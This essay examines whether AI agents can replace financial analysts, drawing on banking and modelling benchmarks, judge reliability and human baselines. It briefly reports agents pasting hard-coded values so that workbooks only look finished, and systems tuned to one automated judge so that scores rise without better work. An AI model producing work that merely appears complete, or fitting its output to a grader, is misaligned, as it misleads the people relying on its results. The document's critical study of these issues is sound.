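# Can AI agents replace professional financial analysts? Benchmark evidence, overstated claims and human validation

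## What financial analysts do and what replacing them could mean

A financial analyst studies companies, securities or projects and produces forecasts, valuations and recommendations that other people use to decide where to invest. The United States had about 377,200 financial and investment analysts in 2025, and their median wage was $102,740, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational guide *Financial Analysts*. Much of their work involves financial models, which are spreadsheets that use assumptions, such as next year's sales or the interest rate on a loan, to calculate a result, such as the price a buyer could afford to pay for a company.

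AI agents can now build such models from a written request. An agent is a language model that completes a task in many steps, using tools such as files, code and search. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups and companies published benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with a fixed grading method, to measure how good the agents' work is. People now cite the scores both as proof that agents can replace analysts and as proof that they can't. Some of the disagreement is about the evidence, but much of it arises because people mean different things by "analyst" and "replace".

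### Who counts as an analyst

In most of the debate about AI, the analyst is a junior investment banker. Investment banks advise companies on mergers and acquisitions and help them raise money, and the juniors prepare the numbers and documents. To build *BankerToolBench*, a benchmark of 100 tasks based on this work, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) asked 193 current and former bankers how often each kind of assignment came up and how long it took, and set the mix of tasks accordingly. Financial modelling accounts for 37 tasks, valuation and pricing for 30, and client materials for 27. The client materials include pitchbooks, the slide decks banks use to try to win a company's business. Excel workbooks feature in 86 tasks and slide decks in 51, often together. Each request is written like a message from a senior banker, giving the objective and constraints but leaving much of the method to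 the junior. Bankers needed five hours per task on average, and as many as 21.

An equity research analyst follows a group of listed companies, usually in one industry, and publishes reports on them for investors. Each report contains an earnings forecast, a valuation and a rating of the share. It is based on a financial model, but it gives investors a named analyst's opinion. That opinion draws on more than company filings. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists meeting with company officials to understand a company's prospects among an analyst's typical duties.

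Corporate planning analysts work inside ordinary companies, where they prepare budgets and forecasts for managers and explain why actual results differed. The career guide Vault describes senior analysts at larger companies who help other departments with financial analysis and business planning. Much of what these analysts need to know, such as why a factory is running late or which sales manager tends to overpromise, does not appear in public filings.

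Analysts' work varies with seniority as well as employer. According to Vault, entry-level analysts mostly do research and compile data under direct supervision, while senior analysts often have the authority to decide on a purchase or sale. Spreadsheet work is only part of all these jobs. O*NET's *Financial and Investment Analysts*, the US government's inventory of the occupation's tasks, lists 26. One explicitly mentions financial models, and several more, such as pricing securities, would normally involve one. Others include inspecting a company's facilities, maintaining client relationships, working with lawyers and accountants, and training junior colleagues.

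### The models they build

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the financial data group S&P Global and its AI subsidiary Kensho, treats five kinds of financial model as the core of corporate finance. A finance professional who helped design the tasks estimated that the quickest kind takes 8 to 10 hours and the slowest up to 16.

Much of an analyst's other work builds on the three-statement model, which makes linked forecasts of a company's income statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement. If the analyst raises the sales forecast, profit rises and adds to retained earnings on the balance sheet, customers owe more in unpaid bills, and the cash balance changes by the remainder. A balance sheet that doesn't balance is a sign that one of the links is broken.

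A discounted cash flow (DCF) model estimates what a business is worth from the cash it will generate. Money that arrives later is worth less now: at a rate of 8% a year, 108 next year is worth 100 today. For a whole company the usual rate is the weighted average cost of capital, or WACC, which blends the return that shareholders require with the after-tax interest rate on the company's debt, each in proportion to its share of the financing. The analyst forecasts cash flows one by one for five or ten years and then needs a single figure for everything after that, the terminal value. If cash flows grow at a constant rate forever, the formula is short:

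value = next year's cash flow / (WACC − growth)

If next year's cash flow is 100, the WACC is 8% and growth is 2%, the terminal value is 100 / (0.08 − 0.02) = 1,667. If the 100 arrives in year six, after five years of separate forecasts, 1,667 is the value at the end of year five, and the analyst has to discount it to get today's value of about 1,134 (1,667 / 1.08⁵). The formula only works if growth is below the WACC. The textbook chapter *Closure in Valuation* sets a tighter limit, the growth rate of the economy, because no company can outgrow its economy forever.

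The terminal value often makes up most of the estimate. In a valuation of the brewer Heineken from September 2019, Aswath Damodaran, who teaches finance at New York University, used a cost of equity of 7.66% and an after-tax cost of debt of 1.13%. Weighting them at roughly 60% and 40% gave a WACC of 5.04%. The first ten years of cash flows had a present value of €15.3 billion, and the terminal value had a present value of €36.4 billion, about 70% of the total. After subtracting debt and adding cash, Damodaran valued the shares at €59.65 each, while the market price was €93.25. A DCF is very sensitive to its discount rate, so a gap that large can arise without an arithmetic mistake.

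A leveraged buyout (LBO) model describes the purchase of a company largely with borrowed money. Suppose a fund buys a business for 100, of which 60 is debt. Over five years, the business repays 30 of the debt out of its own cash. The fund then sells it for 100, repays the remaining 30 and keeps 70. That is a return of nearly 12% a year on the fund's original 40, although the business has not gained value. A real model has to track this in detail. One *FrontierFinance* task concerns the buyout of the games company Electronic Arts at $210 a share, or about $54.6 billion for all the shares, with $18 billion of new long-term debt in two layers and rules for which layer the company repays first. LBO models also tend to contain a loop, because interest depends on the remaining debt, which depends on spare cash, which depends on interest. The task requires a switch that turns the loop off.

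A merger model combines the finances of two companies to show how a deal would change the buyer's earnings per share. Suppose the buyer earns 100 and has 50 shares, which is 2.00 a share, and the target earns 20. If the buyer pays with 8 new shares, the combined company earns 120 on 58 shares, or 2.07 a share, and bankers call the deal accretive. If it pays with 12 new shares, earnings fall to 1.94 a share and the deal is dilutive. Cost savings, borrowing and accounting adjustments make the calculation much more complicated.

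Analysts build the lender model from the point of view of a bank or bondholder, who gains little if the company thrives and loses a lot if it can't pay. They project cash flow, compare it with what the company owes, and deliberately test bad scenarios. For example, if operating profit is 300 and interest is 100, profit covers interest three times. If the loan agreement requires at least two times, a 40% fall in profit would cut the ratio to 1.8 and put the borrower in breach.

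### How an agent builds a workbook

A language model on its own only produces text. To make a spreadsheet, it needs a harness, which is software that gives the model tools and runs its steps. Krumdick and colleagues used a deliberately minimal harness with a command line and control of a desktop computer. In Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026), which tests the same kind of work, agents do nearly everything with two tools. One reads the input files and writes the workbook, and the other recalculates and checks it.

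The agent begins by opening the source files or fetching company filings with short commands. It then writes a program that creates the workbook, with its tabs, labels, inputs and formulas, rather than filling in cells one by one as a person would. In Krumdick and colleagues' runs, the program was typically a single block of Python, hundreds of lines long.

The next step is recalculation, because openpyxl, a common Python library for Excel files, can write a formula into a cell but can't calculate the result. An agent that reopens the file without recalculating it will usually find the cells for its totals empty. Lau and colleagues therefore instruct agents to recalculate the workbook in LibreOffice, a free office suite, before reading the results. The agent can then inspect the workbook, correct it and finish.

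Agents differ a lot in how much they inspect their spreadsheets. Krumdick and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 frequently opened its spreadsheets in LibreOffice, while Gemini 3.1 Pro never used the desktop. An agent can also do the arithmetic in Python and paste in the answers as hard-coded values instead of writing live formulas. Such a workbook can look finished, but its results don't update when someone changes an input.

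The harness also affects the outcome, though perhaps less than one might expect. When Lau and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 in three harnesses, its average scores were within about two percentage points of each other, but the time per task ranged from 16 to 30 minutes.

### Four meanings of "replace"

In *Wall Street's AI strategy could destroy its leadership pipeline*, Adams (2026) recounts an interview with the chief executive of an investment bank. The executive said that Claude and specialist tools such as Rogo, a product for bankers, could now do most of an analyst's tasks faster and more accurately, and concluded that banks need fewer analysts. The executive moved from a claim about tasks to a claim about jobs without noting the difference. These are two of at least four claims that people call replacement.

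The most modest claim is that an agent automates a task, such as pulling five years of figures out of a company's filings. Lau and colleagues say many bankers already use AI this way, handing over parts of their work and doing the rest themselves.

A larger claim is that an agent produces a whole deliverable, such as a buyout model, and an analyst then checks it, repairs it and takes responsibility for it. The finance benchmarks come closest to testing this arrangement because they give the agent a request and grade the finished files.

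Another claim is that a firm needs fewer analysts. Evidence for this would come from hiring figures, which are currently mixed. Fortune's *Banks lay groundwork for mass workforce cuts as AI takes hold* (2026) reported that banks were cutting junior analyst classes by as much as two-thirds. A Chinese account of the same story, 董's *全球大行正“达成共识”*, traces that number to a partner at QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI arm, so it is one adviser's upper figure, not a count across the industry. Crosman's *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs* (2026) reported hiring freezes in some areas of banking. But Davies wrote in *Morning Coffee*, a column for finance workers, in November 2026 that graduate hiring had not fallen across the industry. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of financial and investment analysts to grow by 7% between 2025 and 2035, although its category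 includes far more than junior bankers.

The most ambitious claim is that an agent does the whole job and no analyst is responsible for the result. High-frequency trading is something of a precedent, since algorithms took over decisions that human traders used to make. Lau and colleagues draw this comparison and add that firms hand over an entire workflow only once a system runs reliably from end to end. Krumdick and colleagues evidently expect people to read the claim of full replacement into their results, since they warn in their ethics statement against taking the benchmark as evidence that language models can replace financial professionals.

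These claims don't necessarily follow from one another. A bank might shrink its analyst class because agents had automated enough small tasks, without ever trusting one with a complete model. Or it might let agents draft every model and still hire more people, because cheaper analysis lets it pursue more deals. Adams wants banks to do the latter, partly because junior analysts are apprentices who later become senior bankers.

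### The argument in five premises

The case for replacement usually starts from a score. In October 2026, for instance, Claude Fable 5.1 led Vals AI's ranking with 76.67%. To get from a number like that to the conclusion that a bank can do without its analysts, one has to accept five premises:

1. Usability: a high score means a usable deliverable.
2. Parity: the deliverable matches what professionals produce.
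3. Judgement: the agent supplies the judgement as well as the spreadsheet.
4. Coverage: the tested tasks make up the job.
5. Checking: people can catch the remaining errors for less than the agent saves.

Any of these premises could fail while the others hold. A workbook might be usable but worse than an analyst's. It might match the analyst's because the request had already settled the hard questions. The Electronic Arts task, for example, fixes the offer price, the loan terms and the tax rate, and leaves the agent to forecast the business. An agent might handle every tested task without ever having to deal with a client. The checking premise depends on how long the checking takes and how much the agent costs. If an analyst needs ten hours to build a model and four to check and repair the agent's version, the bank saves six hours of the analyst's time but has to pay for the agent. If the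 checking takes eleven hours, the bank would do better to leave the work with the analyst.

How many of the premises an advocate needs depends on which replacement the advocate has in mind.

| Meaning of "replace" | Usability | Parity | Judgement | Coverage | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automating a task | no | no | no | no | yes, for that task |
| Producing a deliverable that a person reviews | yes | no | no | no | yes |
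| Needing fewer analysts | yes | roughly | no | in part | yes |
| Doing the whole job with no responsible analyst | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, without an analyst to do it |

Automating a single task requires very little of an agent. An agent that fails at buyout models may still be excellent at extracting figures, so scores for complete workbooks are the wrong evidence here. For a deliverable that someone will review, the agent has to produce a draft worth starting from, and reviewing it has to take less work than the draft saves. The draft can be somewhat worse than a professional's if the repairs are quick. The agent doesn't need good judgement either, provided the reviewer sets the assumptions or is willing to overrule the agent's.

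Cutting headcount requires more. If the agent's work falls well short of what the departed analysts produced, the remaining staff will spend the hours the bank had hoped to save making up the difference. The remaining staff can supply the judgement, so the agent doesn't have to. The tested tasks don't have to be the entire job, but they must fill enough of the week for the saved hours to add up to whole positions. Even then, the conclusion that the bank can cut jobs assumes that demand for analysis won't rise much as it gets cheaper.

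Removing the responsible analyst requires all five premises to hold, and it makes the checking premise harder to satisfy. Nobody reads the financial model before it goes to the client, so the client has to find any errors that automated checks miss.

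## What a benchmark score says about whether the work is usable

Claude Fable 5.1's score of 76.67% is an average of partial marks. Whether a banker could use the workbooks depends on which marks they lost, since a wrong font colour takes a minute to fix but a wrong purchase price makes every figure that depends on it wrong. BankerToolBench offers the best evidence on this because Lau and colleagues measured the agents' outputs in several ways and got results ranging from 58% to zero.

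### How BankerToolBench grades a deliverable

The benchmark's builders consulted 502 current and former investment bankers. Of these, 172 built the tasks, which took them more than 5,700 hours. The rest, about two-thirds, only answered questions: 193 took the survey about assignments, 129 took another about where AI would be valuable, and 8 gave hour-long interviews.

At least four bankers worked on each task. The first wrote a request that resembled a job they had done at their own bank, completed it, and compared the result with an agent's attempt. The first banker then wrote a rubric, a list of criteria that a deliverable either passes or fails. A second banker reviewed the first banker's request, answer and rubric until both were satisfied, and two final reviewers could still reject the task. Early rubrics for similar tasks varied haphazardly, so Lau and colleagues gave the bankers templates,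 drafts from a language model and target weights for each category of criterion.

The average rubric has 150 criteria, and they vary enormously in importance. One criterion for a merger model requires first-year earnings per share within five cents of $2.70. Another, for a slide deck, requires a standard blue colour palette, and an agent failed it by using Netflix red. Critical criteria have a weight of 10, major ones 5, minor ones 3, and those that are merely nice to have 1. A deliverable's rubric score is:

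score = 100 × (total weight of the criteria it passes) / (total weight of all criteria)

The headline figure for a model is the average of these scores over the 100 tasks.

Suppose a rubric has 10 critical criteria, 40 major, 60 minor and 40 optional. The total weight is 100 + 200 + 180 + 40 = 520. A deliverable that fails one critical criterion and passes everything else scores 510/520, or 98%. But bankers had reviewed each critical criterion in the benchmark to make sure that failing it would make a deliverable unacceptable to share with a client, so a deliverable can score 98% and still be unusable.

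Under the same rubric, a deliverable that fails all ten critical criteria and passes the rest scores 420/520, or 81%. One that passes every critical and major criterion but fails all the minor and optional ones scores 300/520, or 58%, though a banker would presumably prefer it. Real deliverables rarely fail in such a tidy pattern, but the examples show that readers can learn little from the score alone about the worst error in a file.

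### An agent as the judge

Running nine models three times each on 100 tasks produces 2,700 sets of files, which require roughly 400,000 pass-or-fail decisions. That is too many for a team of bankers to make, so Lau and colleagues use an automated judge, a language model called Gandalf, to grade the deliverables. Gandalf is an agent that can open a workbook, run code on it and look up company filings before it decides on a criterion, and it follows a written guide to bankers' conventions. A simpler judge that first converted the workbook to text would have only the cell values, so it couldn't distinguish a live formula from a typed number. Gandalf takes about seven minutes to grade each task and costs about 50 cents.

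To test the judge, Gandalf, two bankers independently graded 1,356 criteria on 13 tasks, and a third settled their disagreements. Gandalf matched the final decisions 88.2% of the time. The two bankers agreed with each other on 84.6% of the criteria, so Lau and colleagues conclude that the judge is about as reliable as a trained person. A closer comparison is how often each banker matched the final decisions, which was 90.9% for one and 85.8% for the other. Gandalf's rate falls between theirs, so the conclusion holds, at least for those 13 tasks.

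However, the judge tends to be too lenient. It passed 18.6% of the criteria that the bankers had failed, and failed only 6.7% of those they had passed. Among criteria about following instructions, it passed nearly 40% of those the bankers had failed. If the overall error rates apply across the benchmark, a reported score of 58% corresponds to a true score of about 53%.

A bigger worry is that developers may tailor a system to a particular judge. *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026) describes a system that produces seventeen kinds of banking document. Between rounds of grading, coding agents revised its templates and prompts, mostly to fix defects quoted in the previous round's verdicts. A rising score may then reflect better documents or just documents tailored to one judge's grading. Testing the judge's accuracy on a fixed set of old outputs doesn't rule out the second possibility.

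### From 58% to zero

GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, did best of the nine models on BankerToolBench. How well it did depends on what one counts.

| What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Average rubric score | 58% |
| Tasks scoring above 80 on a single run | 16% |
| Tasks scoring above 80 on all three runs | 13% |
| Tasks with every critical criterion passed | 2% |
| Deliverables that bankers rated as ready to send | 0% |

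The last row comes from a separate exercise in which 21 bankers made 172 ratings of deliverables from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They rated each deliverable on a five-point scale for how close it was to something they would send to a senior colleague. None received the top rating, "Sendable as-is". With only 172 ratings, the true rate could still be one or two per cent, but not much higher.

The 80-point threshold also comes from these ratings. Lau and colleagues counted a deliverable as acceptable if a banker thought it needed light edits at most, then looked for the rubric score that best predicted acceptance. Deliverables above 80 were 3.35 times as likely to be acceptable as those below, but this doesn't mean that bankers would accept most of them. If they accepted 10% of the deliverables below the threshold, for instance, they would accept only about a third of those above it. The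 16% is therefore the share of deliverables with a high score, and the share that bankers would accept could be quite different. Also, when one banker gave a deliverable a good rating, a second banker usually didn't.

The figure for critical criteria has a different weakness. A deliverable must meet every critical criterion to pass, so the judge's errors can make the pass rate too low. Suppose a deliverable meets ten critical criteria and the judge correctly marks each one as met 93.3% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, the judge will pass the deliverable only about half the time (0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.50). On those assumptions, the true figure for GPT-5.4 could be nearer 4% than 2%, which should not change a bank's conclusion.

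If GPT-5.4 had a 16% chance of success on every task, it would succeed three times in a row on only 0.4% of them. It actually did so on 13%. So its successes were mostly not luck. It could do about 13 tasks every time and a handful sometimes, and it never reached the threshold on more than 80. A bank that could identify in advance the tasks the model does reliably might get a lot of use out of it, even with a 16% pass rate. Performance in accounting seems less predictable. In Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp*, which covers 160 tasks at 10 simulated companies, Claude Fable 5 met 56.4% of the criteria on a typical attempt, but Mercor stresses that models rarely succeed consistently. A user who gets one good set of accounts can't assume that next month's will be as good.

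All these figures are based on a fairly high standard, and an analyst who plans to revise a draft can accept much less. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready*, whose headline mistakes the number of people consulted for the number of raters, reports that more than half of the 21 bankers would have used the agent's output as a starting point rather than start from scratch. This is the study's most favourable result for having agents draft and analysts finish. However, the bankers only stated a preference, and they didn't then do timed repairs of the files.

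Scores also vary widely between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. GPT-5.4 scored 64% on tasks about raising equity and 42% on tasks about raising debt. The nine AI models averaged 58% on lists of potential buyers or acquisition targets and 35% on merger models. Scores rose significantly when Lau and colleagues added background knowledge and formatting guidance to the requests that a human junior wouldn't need. A bank could do the same, but someone would have to write the longer requests.

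### Right formulas, wrong numbers

The Excel Modeling Benchmark tests agents on 51 private tasks, each of which would take an expert at least five hours. The tasks fall into seven categories that count equally towards the final score, and each agent attempts every task in two modes.

In template mode, the agent receives a workbook from which an expert has removed all the values and formulas, leaving only the structure. The agent fills it in, and the score is the proportion of graded cells whose values match the expert's. In scratch mode, the agent builds the workbook from nothing, and an automated judge grades it using a rubric. The judge compares values with the expert's answer, checks whether formulas refer to the correct inputs, and assesses presentation, such as colour coding and source citations. Vals AI recalculates the workbook in Microsoft Excel before grading. On some tasks, it also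 switches the workbook between optimistic and pessimistic cases to see whether the results remain correct.

Exact matching is a harsh rule for this kind of work. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) points out that two sound models of the same company can differ in their sales forecasts, financing and discount rates. Matching is reasonable when the request specifies those choices, but much less so when it leaves them open.

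Fable 5.1's overall score of 76.67% combines 80.8% in template mode with 72.6% in scratch mode. In scratch mode, it passed 89% of the formula checks and 81% of the presentation checks, but only 64% of the numerical checks. Other leading models show nearly the same gap. A workbook can have the right formulas and the wrong numbers because a correct formula still gives a wrong result when its inputs are wrong.

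In the previous section's terminal value example, next year's cash flow was 100, the WACC 8% and growth 2%. If an agent enters a WACC of 7% by mistake, the formula still refers to the correct cells and passes its check, but it gives 100 / (0.07 − 0.02) = 2,000 instead of 1,667. That error carries through to the value of the company, then the value of its shares, then the price per share. One mistaken input therefore causes at least four numerical failures and no formula failures.

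This makes the 64% hard to interpret. It might overstate how usable the work is, because the final number, which the client reads, is at the end of a chain of calculations and so is more exposed to error than a typical cell. It might also understate it, because a workbook that fails a third of its numerical checks doesn't necessarily need a third of its contents redone. Two workbooks with the same score can need very different amounts of repair. If all the failures come from one input, a reviewer who finds it can fix the file in seconds, but if they come from twenty unrelated mistakes, the reviewer may be better off starting again.

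The category results fit this explanation. Fable 5.1 scored 87% on summaries of company data, where a mistake tends not to affect other figures, and 70% on both LBO and DCF models, which Vals AI describes as one long chain of linked calculations. Vals AI advises readers to treat high scores as a sign of substantial but incomplete work, not client-ready deliverables.

Even the share of correct numbers doesn't determine how many workbooks are correct. Suppose two agents each build ten workbooks with ten key outputs apiece, and each agent gets 80 of its 100 outputs right. The first agent's 20 mistakes all fall in four workbooks, so the other six have no mistakes. The second agent makes two mistakes in every workbook, so none of its workbooks is fully correct.

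### Newer models and longer tasks

GPT-5.4 is now several generations old, so its 2% and 16% are not estimates of what agents can do in December 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the one useful model the two benchmarks have in common, scored 53.6% on BankerToolBench and 52.6% on the October version of the Excel Modeling Benchmark, where Fable 5.1 scored 24 points higher. Current models would very probably beat GPT-5.4 on BankerToolBench by a wide margin too, but one can't infer from the rise in the average score how many more deliverables would pass every critical criterion.

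The BankerToolBench scores that companies have published since then don't settle the question. When the Chinese developer MiniMax released its M3 model, it ran the public tasks on several newer models, including GPT-5.5. It used different harnesses from the original study and its own M2.7 model as the judge. The results may compare those models fairly with one another, but they aren't directly comparable with GPT-5.4's 58%.

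The newer version of the Excel Modeling Benchmark, 1.1, replaced the judge, GPT 5.4 Mini, with the more capable GPT-6 Luna. On 25 November, Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026) listed scores on this version of 77.4% for Claude Fable 5.2, 76.5% for Gemini 4 Neon and 76.0% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The scores of most leading models that appear in both versions changed by about a point or less. But a model called Wonder gained more than five points, more than the gap between first and tenth place in October. Whether the new judge or a fresh set of runs caused the jump, it is a reason to give little weight to a lead of one or two points.

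Progress on shorter tasks has been faster. Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* ranks agents on the banking part of APEX-Agents, another benchmark. Gemini 3.7 Flash leads with an average score of 77.1% and completes 71.3% of the tasks on a single attempt. Its predecessor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, completed 11.9%. The leader's average score and pass rate are 5.8 points apart, compared with more than 40 points on BankerToolBench.

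Part of the reason is the length of the rubrics. The banking tasks in APEX-Agents take a person about an hour and a half, and Lau and colleagues found that graders typically apply fewer than three criteria to each. If an agent passes each criterion 90% of the time and its failures are independent, it will pass every criterion on 73% of tasks with three criteria, 35% of tasks with ten, and practically none with 150. Failures in a real workbook tend to cluster, so the actual decline is less steep, but a longer deliverable still gives the agent more chances to make a disqualifying mistake.

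At the other extreme, the 21 tasks in *DeepFinance* (2026) take professionals 27 hours on average. Each comes with about 19 files and a rubric of 84 criteria. The best of 22 model configurations in November 2026 averaged 57.6%, almost exactly what GPT-5.4 had scored eight months earlier on the five-hour tasks of BankerToolBench. Agents may still have improved in that time, because the newer ones were attempting tasks about five times as long. A percentage from one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of usability on another, and an advocate who cites 77% should be ready to explain which tasks were scored and how.

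### What partial credit is good for

Benchmark designers can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that they usually aim to compare models and track progress, and that partial credit is the right tool for both. If Lau and colleagues had reported only the share of tasks on which a model passed every critical criterion, GPT-5.4 would have scored 2% and nearly all its rivals 1%, so the models would have looked about equally bad. In fact they differed greatly, and GPT-5.2 got a higher rubric score than Grok 4 on 98% of the tasks.

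Bankers also saw such differences when they compared pairs of deliverables for the same task without knowing which model had produced which file. When they had a preference between GPT-5.4 and Grok 4, they chose the deliverable with the higher rubric score 98% of the time. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were more closely matched, they did so 76% of the time. The rubric may have been more reliable than the bankers' judgment in some cases, since many of them later admitted that they had forgotten to check whether key values were live formulas.

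The rankings are also stable. A model's average score varied by only one or two points between runs. Giving every criterion the same weight left GPT-5.4 in first place and moved no model by more than one position. The top two stayed the same in all 500 simulations of the judge's errors. Partial credit is also useful for training. After Lau and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with rubric scores as the reward, its score on unseen tasks rose from 1% to 13%. A reward given only for passing the whole task would have left it almost nothing to learn from.

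But this evidence is about how the models rank. The ranking would stay the same if the judge gave every model ten points too many, or if the rubric gave far too much credit for formatting. Someone arguing that agents can replace analysts needs to know how many deliverables a bank could use, and for what purpose. A benchmark can bring its score closer to measuring this by adding a gate, a check that caps or voids the score if the work fails it, however good the rest is. It can also publish the pass rate next to the average, which requires no further judging.

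The premise that a high rubric score means a usable deliverable is therefore false as a general claim. It is more defensible if "usable" means worth starting from, which is how more than half of the bankers saw the output of models from early 2026. Newer models are considerably better. For work that goes out without review, even the high pass rate on APEX-Agents is discouraging. Gemini 3.7 Flash fails nearly three in ten of those short banking tasks, and the analyst can't tell from the pass rate which ones.

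## How agents compare with professionals on the same work

An agent that fails three in ten short banking tasks may still match professionals, because analysts make mistakes too, and few of them would get full marks on a rubric with 150 criteria. Finding out requires a human baseline, which is the result of people doing the same tasks under the same grading. Human baselines are expensive because some people have to spend days building financial models and others have to spend hours marking them.

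### Ten tasks, three sets of workbooks

The most direct comparison comes from Krumdick and colleagues' FrontierFinance, which has 25 tasks, five for each of five kinds of financial model. A former investment banker and an AI data expert designed the tasks, and a team of finance professionals reviewed them. Whoever attempts a task gets a detailed request and the grading rubric, but has to find the company's filings and build the workbook from scratch.

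The rubrics have up to 140 criteria and deduct more marks for mistakes that would take more work to fix. Each rubric begins with a gate, which a workbook fails if, for example, it uses the wrong fiscal year or contains only typed numbers. Under the LBO rubric, such a workbook scores zero, but Krumdick and colleagues published a score for every workbook and flagged the gate failures separately. The averages below may therefore overstate the performance of whichever side failed the gate more often.

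Finance professionals with two to five years of experience completed ten of the tasks, two of each kind. They were unpaid volunteers who had not helped build the benchmark, and they agreed not to use the plug-ins they normally rely on. Experts then graded the professionals' workbooks and those of the two best agents.

| Task | Kind of model | Professional (%) | GPT-5.4 (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) |
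|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco and Splunk | Merger | 77.5 | 69.9 | 72.9 |
| Johnson & Johnson and Shockwave | Merger | 73.0 | 80.6 | 75.6 |
| Merck | Three-statement | 67.6 | 73.8 | 36.5 |
| Rackspace | Three-statement | 77.4 | 49.2 | 67.6 |
| Electronic Arts | LBO | 72.2 | 77.1 | 76.1 |
| Walgreens | LBO | 74.4 | 61.6 | 35.3 |
| Carnival | Lender | 79.8 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| MGM | Lender | 76.0 | 71.6 | 62.5 |
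| AutoZone | DCF | 88.6 | 78.7 | 58.7 |
| Thor | DCF | 85.0 | 70.5 | 61.1 |
| **Average score** | | 77.2 | 70.9 | 61.8 |
| **Average hours** | | 18.3 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| **Workbooks needing a rebuild** | | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Both agents beat the professional on the Johnson & Johnson merger and the Electronic Arts buyout, and GPT-5.4 also did so on Merck. The professionals scored lowest on these three tasks. Perhaps agents are good at things that people find hard, but there was only one human workbook per task, so the agents may just have been compared with unusually weak work.

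The last row of the table is probably the most useful to a bank. It shows whether graders thought each workbook was worth repairing or would be quicker to redo from scratch. By that measure, GPT-5.4 was nearly level with the professionals, while more of Opus 4.6's workbooks needed redoing than were worth repairing.

The ten tasks give good evidence that Opus 4.6 was worse than these professionals, but only weak evidence that GPT-5.4 was. Opus 4.6 trailed by 15.4 points on average, and a standard 95% confidence interval for its true average gap runs from about 5 to 26 points. GPT-5.4 trailed by 6.3 points on average, and the Rackspace task alone accounts for nearly half of that. Its gap varied so much from task to task that the same interval runs from 1.6 points in GPT-5.4's favour to 14.1 points in the professionals'. Krumdick and colleagues call a gap of about 6% a critical threshold in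 professional usefulness, which is too strong a claim when the true difference might be zero.

The grading adds some uncertainty. A finance expert marked the human workbooks, but a team of data annotators with finance degrees marked the agents', and an analyst checked their scorecards. The annotators' scores had a correlation of 0.965 with the lead expert's, where 1 is perfect. This suggests that they ranked workbooks in much the same order as the expert, but it is little evidence that they were equally strict, because a grader who took ten points off every workbook would still have a perfect correlation with the expert. A small difference in strictness could erase a six-point gap or double it.

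The agents were clearly faster. The slowest agent run took about an hour and a half, while the fastest professional took six and a half hours. The professionals' average of 18.3 hours is probably too high for an analyst at work. The benchmark's designers had estimated 12.5 hours, and the volunteer professionals lost time by following an unfamiliar rubric without their usual tools. They built the lender models much faster than the other models, partly because they had just built LBO models with similar logic.

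Agents are fast, and each run cost about $15, so a bank could also run several on the same task. If it had run both agents and always picked the better workbook, the average score would have been 73.0%, about four points below the professionals' average. But someone would have to grade both workbooks to know which was better.

Professionals and agents made different kinds of mistakes, so their work wouldn't be interchangeable even if their scores were equal. The professionals built mechanically sound workbooks but lost marks for lazy forecasts, such as holding a cost at a flat percentage of sales when the history showed a trend. The agents extracted and explained information well but lost marks for unreliable formulas and structure, which a reviewer used to juniors' mistakes wouldn't be looking for.

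### The same agents under an automated judge

Expert grading took more than two and a half hours per task, so Krumdick and colleagues also tried an automated judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with access to company filings and a tool for reading workbooks. When the judge had only a general scale from 0 to 100, written by someone without financial expertise, its scores had a correlation of 0.20 with the experts'. With the detailed rubric, the correlation rose to about 0.62. Even then, the judge's scores still accounted for only about 38% of the variation in the experts' scores (0.62²).

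The judge also scored the work far too high. It gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5% over all 25 tasks, whereas the experts gave it 70.9% on the ten they scored. The other 15 tasks may have been easier, but the judge overrated the agents' work on all five kinds of financial model. On DCF models, it gave GPT-5.4 an average of 97.4%, while the experts' two DCF scores were 78.7% and 70.5%.

A human baseline is only informative if the people and the agents face equally strict graders. Experts scored GPT-5.4 six points below the professionals, but the judge's score of 87.5% would put it ten points above the professionals' 77.2%. The judge's score of 83.0% for Opus 4.6 would also put that model ahead of the professionals. The judge scored its own model, Sonnet 4.6, slightly above Opus 4.6, and Krumdick and colleagues left Sonnet out of part of their analysis because of this bias.

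### Wins and ties on GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) does not use a rubric in its main comparison. It contains 1,320 tasks collected from professionals in 44 occupations, along with the deliverables those professionals had produced. The professionals had an average of 14 years of experience. The five finance and insurance occupations are financial and investment analysts, financial managers, personal financial advisers, securities sales agents and customer service representatives.

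The grader, another expert in the same occupation, sees the request and two unlabelled deliverables, one from the professional and one from the model, and ranks them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the outcome as a win for the model if the grader prefers its deliverable, a tie if the grader considers the two equally good, and a loss otherwise. The grading is not perfectly blind, because experts could sometimes recognise a model's style and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

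Companies usually report wins and ties together, so a score above 50% doesn't necessarily mean that a model did better than the professionals. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the professionals and graders call a tie in 20% of comparisons. The model wins 40% and loses 40%, so its combined score for wins and ties is 60%. In general, a model that is as good as the professionals scores 50% plus half the share of ties.

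Even so, scores have risen quickly. In the original study, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 lost only 15.1% of its comparisons, so unless at least about 70% were ties, graders preferred its work more often than they preferred the professionals'. This is the best evidence for parity so far, and these professionals had much more experience than the FrontierFinance volunteers.

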